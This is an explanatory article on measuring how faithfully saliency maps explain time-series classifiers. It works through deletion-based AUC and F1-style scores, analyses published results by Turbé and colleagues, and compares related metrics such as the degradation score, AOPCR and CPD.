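# Measuring the fidelity of time-series saliency maps with AUC and F1 scores

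## What is a faithful saliency map for a time series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage at a heart electrode or the signal from an engine sensor. In time-series classification, a trained model, often a neural network, assigns a whole recording to one of several classes, such as "fault" or "no fault". A saliency map is meant to explain one such decision by giving each time point a relevance, a number that estimates how much the point mattered to the model's output. Many methods exist for making these maps, and they often give different results. Researchers therefore try to measure a map's fidelity, or how well it reflects what the model used. One common approach is to overwrite the points with the highest relevance, record how far the model's output falls, and summarize the result as a single number, such as an area under a curve (AUC) or a score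 modeled on the F1 score from statistics.

A medical example shows why such a number would be useful. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway that carries the heart's electrical signal to its right side. They used 6,877 electrocardiograms (ECGs), of which 1,857 showed the condition. Each ECG has twelve leads, or channels, which trace the same heartbeat from different angles. For each lead, the researchers averaged the patient's beats into one typical beat, a 0.9-second window around the main spike, and gave the network the twelve averaged beats.

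They then applied four explanation methods to the same prediction, which a Transformer made from one patient's recording. The four maps looked very different. KernelSHAP scattered relevance over the traces with no clear region, while Shapley Value Sampling concentrated it in a single compact stretch. The paper also introduced an AUC score and an F1-style score for deciding which map comes closest to what the network did.

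Relevance is positive when a reading counts in favour of the class being explained and negative when it counts against it, although some older methods produce only positive values. In a recording with several channels, every reading in every channel gets its own relevance, so one moment in the ECG has twelve relevance values. The output being explained is usually the predicted probability, which the network computes in its last step by converting its raw class scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Turbé and colleagues use this probability because, they argue, the raw scores can reflect things unrelated to how the network tells the classes apart.

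### Six ways of making a map

The six methods in their comparison all measure the recording against a reference input (often called a baseline) that represents the absence of information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading along the way. The relevances then sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), compares each unit's activity on the actual input with its activity on the reference, and propagates the differences to the input in one backward pass.

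The other four methods are based on the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input joins the others, taken over every order in which the inputs could join. A long recording has too many possible orders to compute this exactly. Shapley Value Sampling averages over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP replaces random groups of readings with reference values and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this linear model estimate the Shapley values. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) describes GradientSHAP as adding noise to the input, picking a point on the path between a reference and the input, and measuring the model's sensitivity there. DeepSHAP, also known as DeepLiftShap, runs DeepLIFT against a set of references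 and averages the results.

When four maps differ, more than one of them may still be right. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy case in which a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a reference of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues see no clear reason to prefer one answer. So some of the disagreement between maps comes from different notions of credit, and some from methods that track the model badly. We can't tell the two apart by looking at the maps alone.

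### Fidelity and plausibility

A cardiologist shown the four ECG maps would probably pick the one from Shapley Value Sampling, because its compact stretch coincides with a feature of the trace that cardiologists look at when they diagnose the condition. That makes the map plausible, but not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness (their word for fidelity) as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

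Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

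They advise keeping human judgement out of fidelity tests. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Expert labels also fail, because they mark what a model *should* use, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

The ECG case is an example. The Shapley Value Sampling map indicated that the network relied almost entirely on a single lead, but cardiologists have further criteria for the same diagnosis that use other leads. If the map is right, scoring it against a cardiologist's annotations would penalise it for leaving out leads that the network barely used. Models also use evidence outside the object they are identifying. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out that an image classifier may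 recognise a half-hidden bicycle by the cyclist. A faithful map would then have to mark the cyclist. Even when researchers plant the distinguishing signal in artificial data, a model may need only part of it.

When a map marks something strange, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model behaves strangely. Sundararajan and colleagues found these two cases so hard to tell apart by experiment that they instead designed Integrated Gradients to meet a list of formal requirements.

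A saliency map can also look convincing without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

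Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however much they randomised. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights, but the ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once when positive and negative relevance were counted separately. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging by eye could conceivably accept such a map as legitimate even when it came from a network trained on random labels.

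These checks can disqualify a method for a given purpose, but passing them is weak evidence of fidelity. It shows that the map depends on the model, but such a map can still mark the wrong points. The verdicts can also change with the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduces image tasks with several objects per picture, only one of which determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on those tasks. The paper adds that nobody knows what the "correct" maps are in general.

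Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies what the model did, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, and answering that requires measuring faithfulness.

### Deletion and retention

Deletion tests are the most direct attempt to measure faithfulness. If a map correctly identifies the points that mattered, overwriting its top points should damage the prediction more than overwriting the same number of points at random. Retention tests instead keep the top points, overwrite everything else, and measure how much of the prediction is preserved. Both tests rely only on the model's own output, so they don't need an expert or an answer key.

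The approach comes from image classification. Samek and colleagues extended an earlier test that flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. They overwrote nine-by-nine-pixel blocks of each photograph with random values, in order of relevance, and tracked how quickly the classifier's score for its predicted class fell. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a method that distributes the output score backwards through the layers, produced the steepest falls on all three. Maps based on plain gradients did worse than a random ordering on one collection, whose photographs differed from those in the classifier's training data.

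Samek and colleagues argued that a heatmap shows which inputs the classifier relies on and need not match human intuition. This is the distinction between fidelity and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out for language models some years later. In language research, the deletion test is called comprehensiveness and the retention test is called sufficiency.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that an image full of random blocks resembles nothing in the training data, so the score might fall merely because the input has become unnatural. Deletion tests have faced this objection ever since.

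In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to time series. They tested five explanation methods on three kinds of network and ten data sets, including heartbeats, engine data and earthquake records. In each recording, they altered the points whose relevance exceeded a threshold, for example the top tenth, and measured the loss of accuracy. As a control, they altered the same number of points at random. If a method works, altering the points it marks as relevant should cause a clearly larger loss than the control.

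### What time series make harder

For photographs, anyone can supplement a deletion test with a rough check of whether the map highlights the bird or the sky. Time series mostly lack that check. Schlegel and colleagues remark that raw recordings are long and hard to interpret even for specialists, so evaluating maps by eye is not feasible. Ismail and colleagues think the problem is even worse with many channels. ECGs are something of an exception because doctors have spent a century learning to read them, but hardly anyone can read the vibrations of a car part as well.

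Neighbouring points in a time series also depend on each other. A heart's voltage changes little from one reading to the next, so if a test overwrites a single reading, most of the lost information can still be recovered from the readings on either side. The network may also rely on a slope or a dip, which no single point contains. Schlegel and colleagues responded with two tests that alter whole stretches. Starting from each highly relevant point, they either reversed the order of the readings that followed or replaced them all with their mean. Reversal has the advantage of keeping every value in the recording and changing only the order.

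Later work has struggled most with the third difficulty. Deleting a point requires putting another value in its place, and no value in a time series naturally means "nothing here". Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black image for photographs, but a zero in sensor data is a measurement like any other. Schlegel and colleagues warn that a sudden zero may itself be the sign of a fault, so a test that replaces points with zeros could remove the evidence for "fault" and add new evidence for it at the same time.

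Their own results depend heavily on this choice. When they tested a small convolutional network with mean values as the replacement, altering random stretches lowered accuracy by 0.10 on their normalised scale, while altering the stretches that DeepLIFT marked lowered it by 0.39. When they instead subtracted each point's value from the maximum, both alterations lowered accuracy by 0.45. The methods and the network were the same in both tests, but anyone who had run only the second would have concluded that DeepLIFT's maps were no better than chance.

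A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), widened the set to seven kinds of alteration. It replaces single points with zeros, flipped values or means, and it either does the same to whole intervals or reorders them. Trying several alterations makes the results less dependent on the quirks of any one, but it doesn't show which result to trust when they disagree.

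The explanation methods have the same problem before any test begins, since they too need a reference that represents absence. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that users of Integrated Gradients usually choose all zeros or the mean of the inputs. Turbé and colleagues used the mean over recordings at each time step for four of their six methods, which for the ECGs amounts to an average patient's heartbeat rather than the absence of one. To delete points, they instead overwrote them with random noise matched to the scale of the recordings, and they trained their networks from the start on recordings that already contained stretches of this noise.

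## How are the AUC and F1 scores calculated?

Turbé and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) compute both scores from the same experiment. They overwrite more and more of the points marked by a recording's saliency map with noise, and record the model's probability for the explained class at each step. They do this twice, starting once with the most relevant points and once with the least relevant. Each run gives a curve showing how far the probability drops as more points are overwritten. The top AUC is the area under the curve that starts with the most relevant points, and the F1-style score combines the areas under both curves.

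### From a map to a curve

Each reading in each channel is a point, so a recording with six channels of 500 time steps has 3,000 points. The procedure first keeps only the points with positive relevance, because Turbé and colleagues want to know what the network used to reach its prediction.

The next step sorts the positive points by relevance and overwrites the top 5% of them, then the top 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and finally all of them. The percentages are of the positive points, not the whole recording, so if 1,500 of the 3,000 points have positive relevance, the smallest deletion overwrites the 75 most relevant points and the next overwrites the top 225. The order within those first 75 points doesn't affect the result, so the test is slightly coarser than "most relevant first" suggests.

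The run in the opposite order overwrites the bottom 5% of the positive points, then the bottom 15%, and so on. Read literally, the published formula would also overwrite every point with zero or negative relevance at the first step, because those points are also below the cut-off. This doesn't quite match the text, which mentions only points with positive relevance. The text is probably the better guide, because the axis in the published plots is labelled only up to 0.6 of all points.

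The new value of each overwritten point is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The networks were trained on inputs containing the same kind of noise.

The model then classifies the damaged recording. If S(X) is its probability for the class on the original recording X, and S(X̄) its probability for the same class on the damaged recording X̄, the normalised score drop is

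(S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a drop of 0.75. Dividing by the original probability makes drops comparable across recordings, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45. The drop can't exceed 1, because a probability can't fall below zero, but it can be negative. If the noise happens to remove evidence against the class, the probability may rise, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.92 gives a drop of −0.15.

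Finally, Turbé and colleagues plot each drop against the fraction of all points overwritten, rather than the percentage of positive points, because explanation methods differ in how many points they mark as positive. Overwriting the top half of the positive points might change 300 points for one map and 1,200 for another, so comparing maps at equal percentages would disadvantage the one with fewer positive points.

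### The area under the top curve

A small example shows how the area comes about. Imagine a recording with only ten points, four of which have positive relevance. To keep the arithmetic short, delete the four one at a time instead of in the percentage steps above, and suppose the model responds like this:

| Points deleted | Fraction of all points | Drop, most relevant first | Drop, least relevant first |
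|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both orders end at 0.9, since by then the same four points have gone.

The drop is zero when nothing is deleted, so the curve starts at the origin. Joining the values for "most relevant first" with straight lines gives four strips with areas of 0.02, 0.055, 0.075 and 0.085, which add up to 0.235. The curve stops at a fraction of 0.4, because no positive points remain, but the area must cover fractions from 0 to 1. Turbé and colleagues therefore add a point at a fraction of 1, at the height of the last measured drop. In the example, this adds a flat stretch from 0.4 to 1 at a height of 0.9, with an area of 0.54. The top AUC is 0.235 + 0.54 = 0.775.

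Without the extension, simply marking more points as positive could raise a map's score. Suppose a second map of the same recording marks eight points as positive and reaches the same final drop of 0.9 more slowly, with intermediate drops of 0.2, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.88. Its measured curve is longer, so it encloses an area of 0.483, compared with 0.235 for the map with four points. With the flat stretch added, the slower map scores 0.663 and the quicker one 0.775. Turbé and colleagues intended the score to favour methods that achieve a large drop with few positive points.

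However, about 70% of the top AUC in the example (0.54 of 0.775) comes from the flat stretch, and so from a single measurement, the drop after all the positive points are gone. The fewer positive points a map has, the more its score depends on that measurement and the less on how it ranked those points relative to each other, and a map with only one positive point has no ranking to test.

So a high top AUC requires a large early drop and a large final drop, preferably from few points. The sizes of the positive relevances matter only for ordering the points, so multiplying every relevance by ten or squaring all the positive ones leaves the score unchanged. Turbé and colleagues examine the sizes separately, with a plot rather than a score. Negative relevance affects the score only indirectly. If a method wrongly gives a negative value to a point that the model relied on, the test never deletes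 that point, and the final drop may be smaller. But correctly identifying the points that counted against the class doesn't raise a method's score, because replacing all its negative values with zeros would give the same result.

### Combining the two ends

The top AUC says little about the other end of the ranking. A map could put the decisive points first and then list the rest of its positive points in any order, and the area would hardly change once the drop was close to 1. The F1-style score is meant to cover that end too. If A is the top AUC and B is the area under the curve that starts with the least relevant points, then

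F1 = A(1 − B) / (A + (1 − B))

Overwriting unimportant points should do little damage, so B should be small and 1 − B large.

The score is named after the F1 score for classifiers, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. With A = 0.9 and 1 − B = 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Turbé and colleagues also call their score a harmonic mean, but their formula omits the usual factor of 2, so it gives half that value, 0.09, and has a maximum of 0.5 instead of 1. A reader who assumes the usual scale from 0 to 1 will judge a map that scores 0.30 much too harshly.

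The paper describes the extra point at the far end for the top curve only, which leaves unclear how to calculate B when the "least relevant first" curve stops early. The choice makes a large difference in the ten-point example. Without an extension, B is the area under the measured part of the curve, 0.125, and the F1 is 0.411. Adding the same flat stretch as for the top curve, which has an area of 0.54, raises B to 0.665 and lowers the F1 to 0.234.

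Including the flat stretch in B can also change which of two maps has the higher F1. Suppose a third map of the same recording marks just one point as positive, and deleting that point alone produces the full drop of 0.9. Its top AUC is 0.855, higher than the 0.775 of the map with four points. If B excludes the flat stretch for both maps, the one-point map also has the higher F1, 0.451 compared with 0.411. If B includes it for both, the one-point map's B is also 0.855, because its two deletion orders are identical, and its F1 is lower, 0.124 compared with 0.234.

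That second result is odd, because the one-point map marked exactly what the model needed. The flat stretch rightly raises A, but it raises B by the same amount, and a high B lowers the F1. The F1 would even rise, to 0.249, if deleting the single point had lowered the probability by only half, because A and B would then both be 0.475. The paper leaves out the detail that determines whether the published scores have this property, although its results offer a clue.

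### The published results

Turbé and colleagues applied the six explanation methods to three kinds of network, each trained on three data sets. The networks were a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the recording; a bidirectional long short-term memory network (Bi-LSTM), which processes it step by step in both directions; and a Transformer, which compares all time steps with each other. The data sets were the heart recordings; FordA, a public set of single-channel recordings from a car subsystem, some containing a specific anomaly; and an artificial set in which the frequencies of two planted waves determine the class.

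Their top AUC values, with a random assignment of relevance in the last column, are:

| Network | Data | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley Value Sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Synthetic | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
| Bi-LSTM | FordA | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.181 |
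| Bi-LSTM | ECG | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.088 |
| CNN | Synthetic | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| CNN | FordA | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| CNN | ECG | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | Synthetic | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.407 |
| Transformer | FordA | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.650 | 0.248 |
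| Transformer | ECG | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.150 | 0.619 | 0.156 |

Shapley Value Sampling ranks first in eight of the nine rows, though GradientSHAP matches it to three decimals in one of them. The exception is the CNN trained on heart recordings, where DeepSHAP leads by a wide margin.

Scores can be compared within a row of the table but hardly at all between rows, because the score of a random map ranges from 0.047 to 0.407. Some networks lose confidence when noise replaces any part of the recording, while others hardly react. For example, DeepLIFT scores 0.309 for the Transformer on FordA, and Integrated Gradients scores 0.313 for the CNN on heart recordings. These scores are nearly equal, but a random map gets 0.248 in the first case and 0.047 in the second, so the DeepLIFT map is only a little better than chance while the Integrated Gradients map is far better.

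Turbé and colleagues write that deleting the points a method marks as most relevant systematically causes a larger drop than deleting random points. The table supports this for five of the methods but not for KernelSHAP, which scores below the random map in four of the nine rows and only slightly above it in the other five. For the Transformer on synthetic data, for example, KernelSHAP scores 0.362 and the random map scores 0.407.

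The F1-style scores mostly give the same ranking as the AUC for the Bi-LSTM and the Transformer. For the Transformer on synthetic data, they range from 0.156 for KernelSHAP to 0.303 for Shapley Value Sampling, with GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients both at 0.301. For the CNN, the two scores put different methods first. On synthetic data, Shapley Value Sampling has the higher top AUC (0.757 against 0.717 for DeepSHAP), but DeepSHAP has the higher F1 (0.284 against 0.276). On FordA, the top AUCs are nearly equal (0.499 and 0.487), but DeepSHAP's F1 is a third higher (0.259 against 0.194).

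The 0.008 gap on synthetic data may not mean much. The replacement noise is random, so repeating the test would give slightly different numbers, and the table doesn't show how much they vary. The gap on FordA is harder to dismiss. It could mean that DeepSHAP is better at identifying the points that the CNN didn't need, or it could be related to how many points each method marks as positive. The F1 score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

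The table has no F1 for the random map either, so readers can't tell how far an F1 of 0.15 or 0.25 is from chance. In *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) report scores for random maps on a dataset closely related to the synthetic data. Across four classifiers, F1 ranged from 0.121 to 0.166 and the top AUC from 0.321 to 0.433. They trained their models without noise and averaged over three other replacement values, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the scores do suggest that KernelSHAP's F1 of 0.156 is about what chance would produce.

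### A score that the formula can't produce

One entry in the F1 results looks like a mistake. For KernelSHAP applied to the CNN on the heart recordings, Turbé and colleagues report an F1 of −0.006 and a top AUC (A) of 0.025. The drop never exceeds 1, so the area B can't exceed 1 either, and 1 − B can't be negative. Since A is positive, F1 can't be negative.

The most likely explanation is that the published F1 is the average of F1 scores computed separately for each recording. Averaging A and B over the data set before combining them cannot produce the published pair, but averaging the separate F1 scores can. For example, two recordings could have maps that are no better than chance, so that A equals B in each. In one, noise lowers the probability and both areas are 0.20. In the other, noise raises it slightly and both areas are −0.15. When A equals B, the formula reduces to A(1 − A), which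 gives 0.16 for the first recording and −0.1725 for the second. The average top AUC is then 0.025 and the average F1 is −0.006, which match the published pair.

These two recordings are invented, so they show only that averaging recording by recording could lead to such a result. The paper defines the drop for a single recording and doesn't state when the averaging happens. A misprint would explain the minus sign just as well.

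Other published values support the same conclusion, though. If a map ranks points at random, corrupting them from the top or the bottom of the ranking should do about the same damage. For KernelSHAP's top AUC of 0.362, reported for the Transformer on synthetic data, the formula would then give an F1 of about 0.23, but the published F1 is 0.156. Serramazza and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.121 to 0.166 for random maps, while the formula gives 0.22 to 0.25 from their average top AUCs.

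Averaging recording by recording would produce this shortfall if recordings differ a lot in how they react to noise. The average of A(1 − A) equals the average of A minus the average of A², and for a given average A, the average of A² grows with the spread. For KernelSHAP's 0.156, the areas would need a standard deviation of about 0.27 between recordings. This is plausible because Serramazza and colleagues found that their classifiers predicted the same class for every recording as the noise increased. Recordings of that class then keep their probability, while the others lose almost all of it.

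This affects any attempt to calculate the missing chance level. For the Transformer on synthetic data, the random map's top AUC is 0.407, so the formula gives an estimated chance F1 of 0.24. DeepLIFT's F1 of 0.243 would then be about the same as chance. If the published scores are averages over single recordings, the chance F1 is probably much lower and DeepLIFT's score well above it. DeepLIFT's top AUC of 0.652 also suggests that it does better than chance.

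The same kind of back-calculation puts B at about 0.55 for Shapley Value Sampling with the Transformer on synthetic data, where the top AUC is 0.943 and the F1 is 0.303. If the scores are averages over recordings, B could be lower, but not below about 0.34 unless some recordings have negative areas. Either figure is high for a curve that begins with the points that matter least. Random deletion produces an area of 0.407 on this network, and deletion guided by a good map should do less damage than that while it is removing unimportant points. A flat stretch at the end of the curve, at the height of the final drop, would easily account for the high value. So the published scores probably extend both curves, although the text mentions extending only one.

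If so, the F1 depends on how much of the recording a map marks as positive. Let p be that share, and suppose deleting all the positive points brings the probability down to zero. Even with a perfect ranking, the flat stretch alone makes B at least 1 − p, so the F1 can't exceed p/(1 + p). With half the points positive, the maximum is 0.33, and the Transformer's best score of 0.303 would be close to it. With 5% positive, the maximum is below 0.05, however well the map identifies what the model uses. A compact map that captures everything the model uses would get a top AUC close to 1 and an F1 close to 0.

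Methods without negative values, such as Saliency, which uses the plain gradient and ignores its sign, can mark every point as positive. In the tests that Serramazza and colleagues ran on a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers, Saliency's top AUC was 0.341, barely above the random map's 0.321 and far below the 0.586 of Integrated Gradients. But its F1 was higher than that of Integrated Gradients, 0.233 against 0.218. The random map also had positive values throughout and its F1 was only 0.121, so Saliency must have identified some of the points that the network could do without, which probably explains part of its lead over Integrated Gradients. The lead may also come partly from the way the areas are completed, since Saliency's curves run across the whole recording and need no flat stretch.

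## How do other deletion and retention scores differ?

Unfinished curves are a problem for the F1-style score because Turbé and colleagues delete only the points with positive relevance. Most other scores use a ranking of every point in the recording, so their curves need no extension. The experiment is otherwise much the same. A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the average change in the output, the area over the curve, the area under it and the area between two curves as ways to summarize step-by-step deletion.

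### Comparing the two ends of the ranking

Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, combine a deletion test with a retention test. Their deletion curve shows the model's probability itself rather than the drop, so a good map produces a small area. Their insertion curve starts from a series that consists entirely of replacement values and restores the original readings, most relevant first. If the top readings are enough for the prediction, the probability rises quickly and the area is large. The score is

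AUC-Difference = area under the insertion curve − area under the deletion curve

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. It is near 1 only if a few points are enough to preserve the prediction on their own and removing them destroys it.

Doddaiah and colleagues sort a background collection of series into clusters and take replacement values from the centre of the cluster farthest from the recording. They compared ten explanation methods on five data sets. On heartbeats classified by a recurrent network, the scores ran from −0.42 to 0.81. A negative score means that the lowest-ranked points mattered more than the highest-ranked ones. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scored −0.32 with the recurrent network but 0.45 with a fully connected network on the same data.

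The degradation score compares two deletion curves instead. Let Mᵢ be the probability after deleting the i most relevant points, and Lᵢ the probability after deleting the i least relevant. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, average the gap over m deletions:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

This score also ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means that both orders do equal damage.

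The two scores look different but are often the same number. Keeping the top 10 of 100 points is the same as deleting the bottom 90, so the insertion curve is the "least relevant first" deletion curve read backwards. Take a recording with four points:

| Points deleted | Probability, most relevant first | Probability, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
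| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gaps after each deletion are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, so the degradation score is 0.4. The area under the insertion curve is 0.7 and the area under the deletion curve is 0.3, so the difference between them is also 0.4. The two scores differ only if they use different replacement values or the deletions stop before the end of the recording. If the deletions stop early, the degradation score doesn't measure whether a few top points are enough.

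The top AUC can be high simply because the model is sensitive to any change, and subtracting one curve from the other protects against this. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes early experiments in which a class probability fell from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever points were altered. Any map would get an excellent top AUC on such a model, but a degradation score near zero. A random map also has an expected degradation score of zero on every network, because its two deletion orders are interchangeable, whereas its expected top AUC varies between networks.

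Unlike the top AUC, which leaves out points with negative relevance, the degradation score can also increase when a map identifies evidence against the class. These points come first in the "least relevant first" order, and if they do count against the class, deleting them raises its probability and widens the gap.

Two maps can have the same degradation score even if their gaps occur at different stages of deletion. If one map has a gap of 0.4 during the first half of the deletions and none afterwards, and another has no gap until the second half and then a gap of 0.4, both score 0.2. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) introduced the Decaying Degradation Score to separate such cases. It gives more weight to early gaps, because a gap after the first few deletions is better evidence that the map correctly identifies the most and least relevant points. Baer and colleagues describe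 the weighting as cubic. With weights proportional to (1 − u)³, for example, where u is the fraction already deleted, the first map would score 0.375 and the second 0.025.

However, the weighting makes the score mostly a deletion test. Late in the "least relevant first" run, only the top points are left, and the test shows whether they can support the prediction alone. In the example, the second half of the curves has about 6% of the weight, so a map that identifies a small sufficient set of points gets little credit for it.

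### Comparing with a random order

The area over the perturbation curve relative to random, or AOPCR, has chance built into it. The test deletes the most relevant 5% of the series, then the next 5%, and stops at 50%. If S(X) is the model's output for the class and S(Xₖ) its output after k blocks, then

AOPC = (1/10) × Σ (S(X) − S(Xₖ))

AOPCR = AOPC of the map − average AOPC of random orders

A higher score is better, and a negative score means that the map did worse than chance. The test never reaches the lower half of the ranking, so that half hardly affects the score. A map with a good top half and a random bottom half can therefore get a perfect score, even though the random half would lower its degradation score.

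In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) used AOPCR to test MILLET, which rebuilds a network to make a separate prediction for every time point. On artificial web-traffic data, SHAP scored −4.020 for one network and MILLET scored 24.880 for another. Early and colleagues note that AOPCR favours sparse maps because they need fewer deletions to lower the prediction.

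A value of 24.880 is too large to come from probabilities. With ten probability drops, the score could exceed that of a random order by at most 10 if the drops are summed, or 1 if they are averaged. The test must therefore use raw class scores, which have no upper limit. A network with larger raw scores can show larger drops for equally good maps, so comparisons between networks are unreliable.

The problem affects one of the study's main comparisons. CAM, an older method that reads relevance from a network's final weights, scored 12.470 on the original InceptionTime network, while MILLET scored 13.192 on its own modified version. Subtracting the result for random orders corrects for chance but not for a difference in scale, so MILLET's small lead could come from the networks rather than the maps.

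### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.6. One reading contributes +0.3, and another contributes −0.3. Deleting the first lowers the probability to 0.3, and deleting the second as well brings it back to 0.6. A test that deletes both at once shows no change, so it makes both readings look unimportant.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that many deletion tests have distorted comparisons of explanation methods. These tests rank points by the size of their relevance, delete a fixed share at once, and compare the prediction before and after. Deleting evidence for and against the prediction together can cancel out the change, so a map that correctly identifies strong evidence on both sides may score lower than one that finds only weak evidence on one side.

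Jang and colleagues therefore delete points one by one and add up every change along the way. Their Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) starts with the points of highest absolute relevance:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the recording after k deletions, F is the list of probabilities for all classes, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes across the classes. A higher score is better. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but starts with the points of lowest absolute relevance, so a lower score is better. Both scores range from 0 to 2K, since each step adds at most 2, by moving a probability of 1 from one class to another.

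In the example, the probability changes by 0.3 twice, which adds up to 0.6. With two classes, the other class's probability changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the formula gives a CPD of 1.2.

Cancellation affects some older scores more than others. Turbé and colleagues delete only points with positive relevance, so a correct signed map prevents the two readings from being deleted together. The degradation score also works if the map has signs. Deleting the most relevant reading first gives probabilities of 0.3 and then 0.6, deleting the least relevant first gives 0.9 and then 0.6, and the score is 0.3. Cancellation becomes a problem when a test ranks points by absolute relevance or the map has no signs.

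Jang and colleagues compared the methods on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. A small recurrent network used 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours to predict whether each patient would die in hospital. The methods included several that learn which points to mark, and their new method, TIMING, which runs Integrated Gradients while leaving random stretches of the recording intact. They replaced deleted points with zeros.

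| Method | Share of predictions that stay the same after deleting 10% (lower is better) | CPD after 50 deletions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed order | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute order | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

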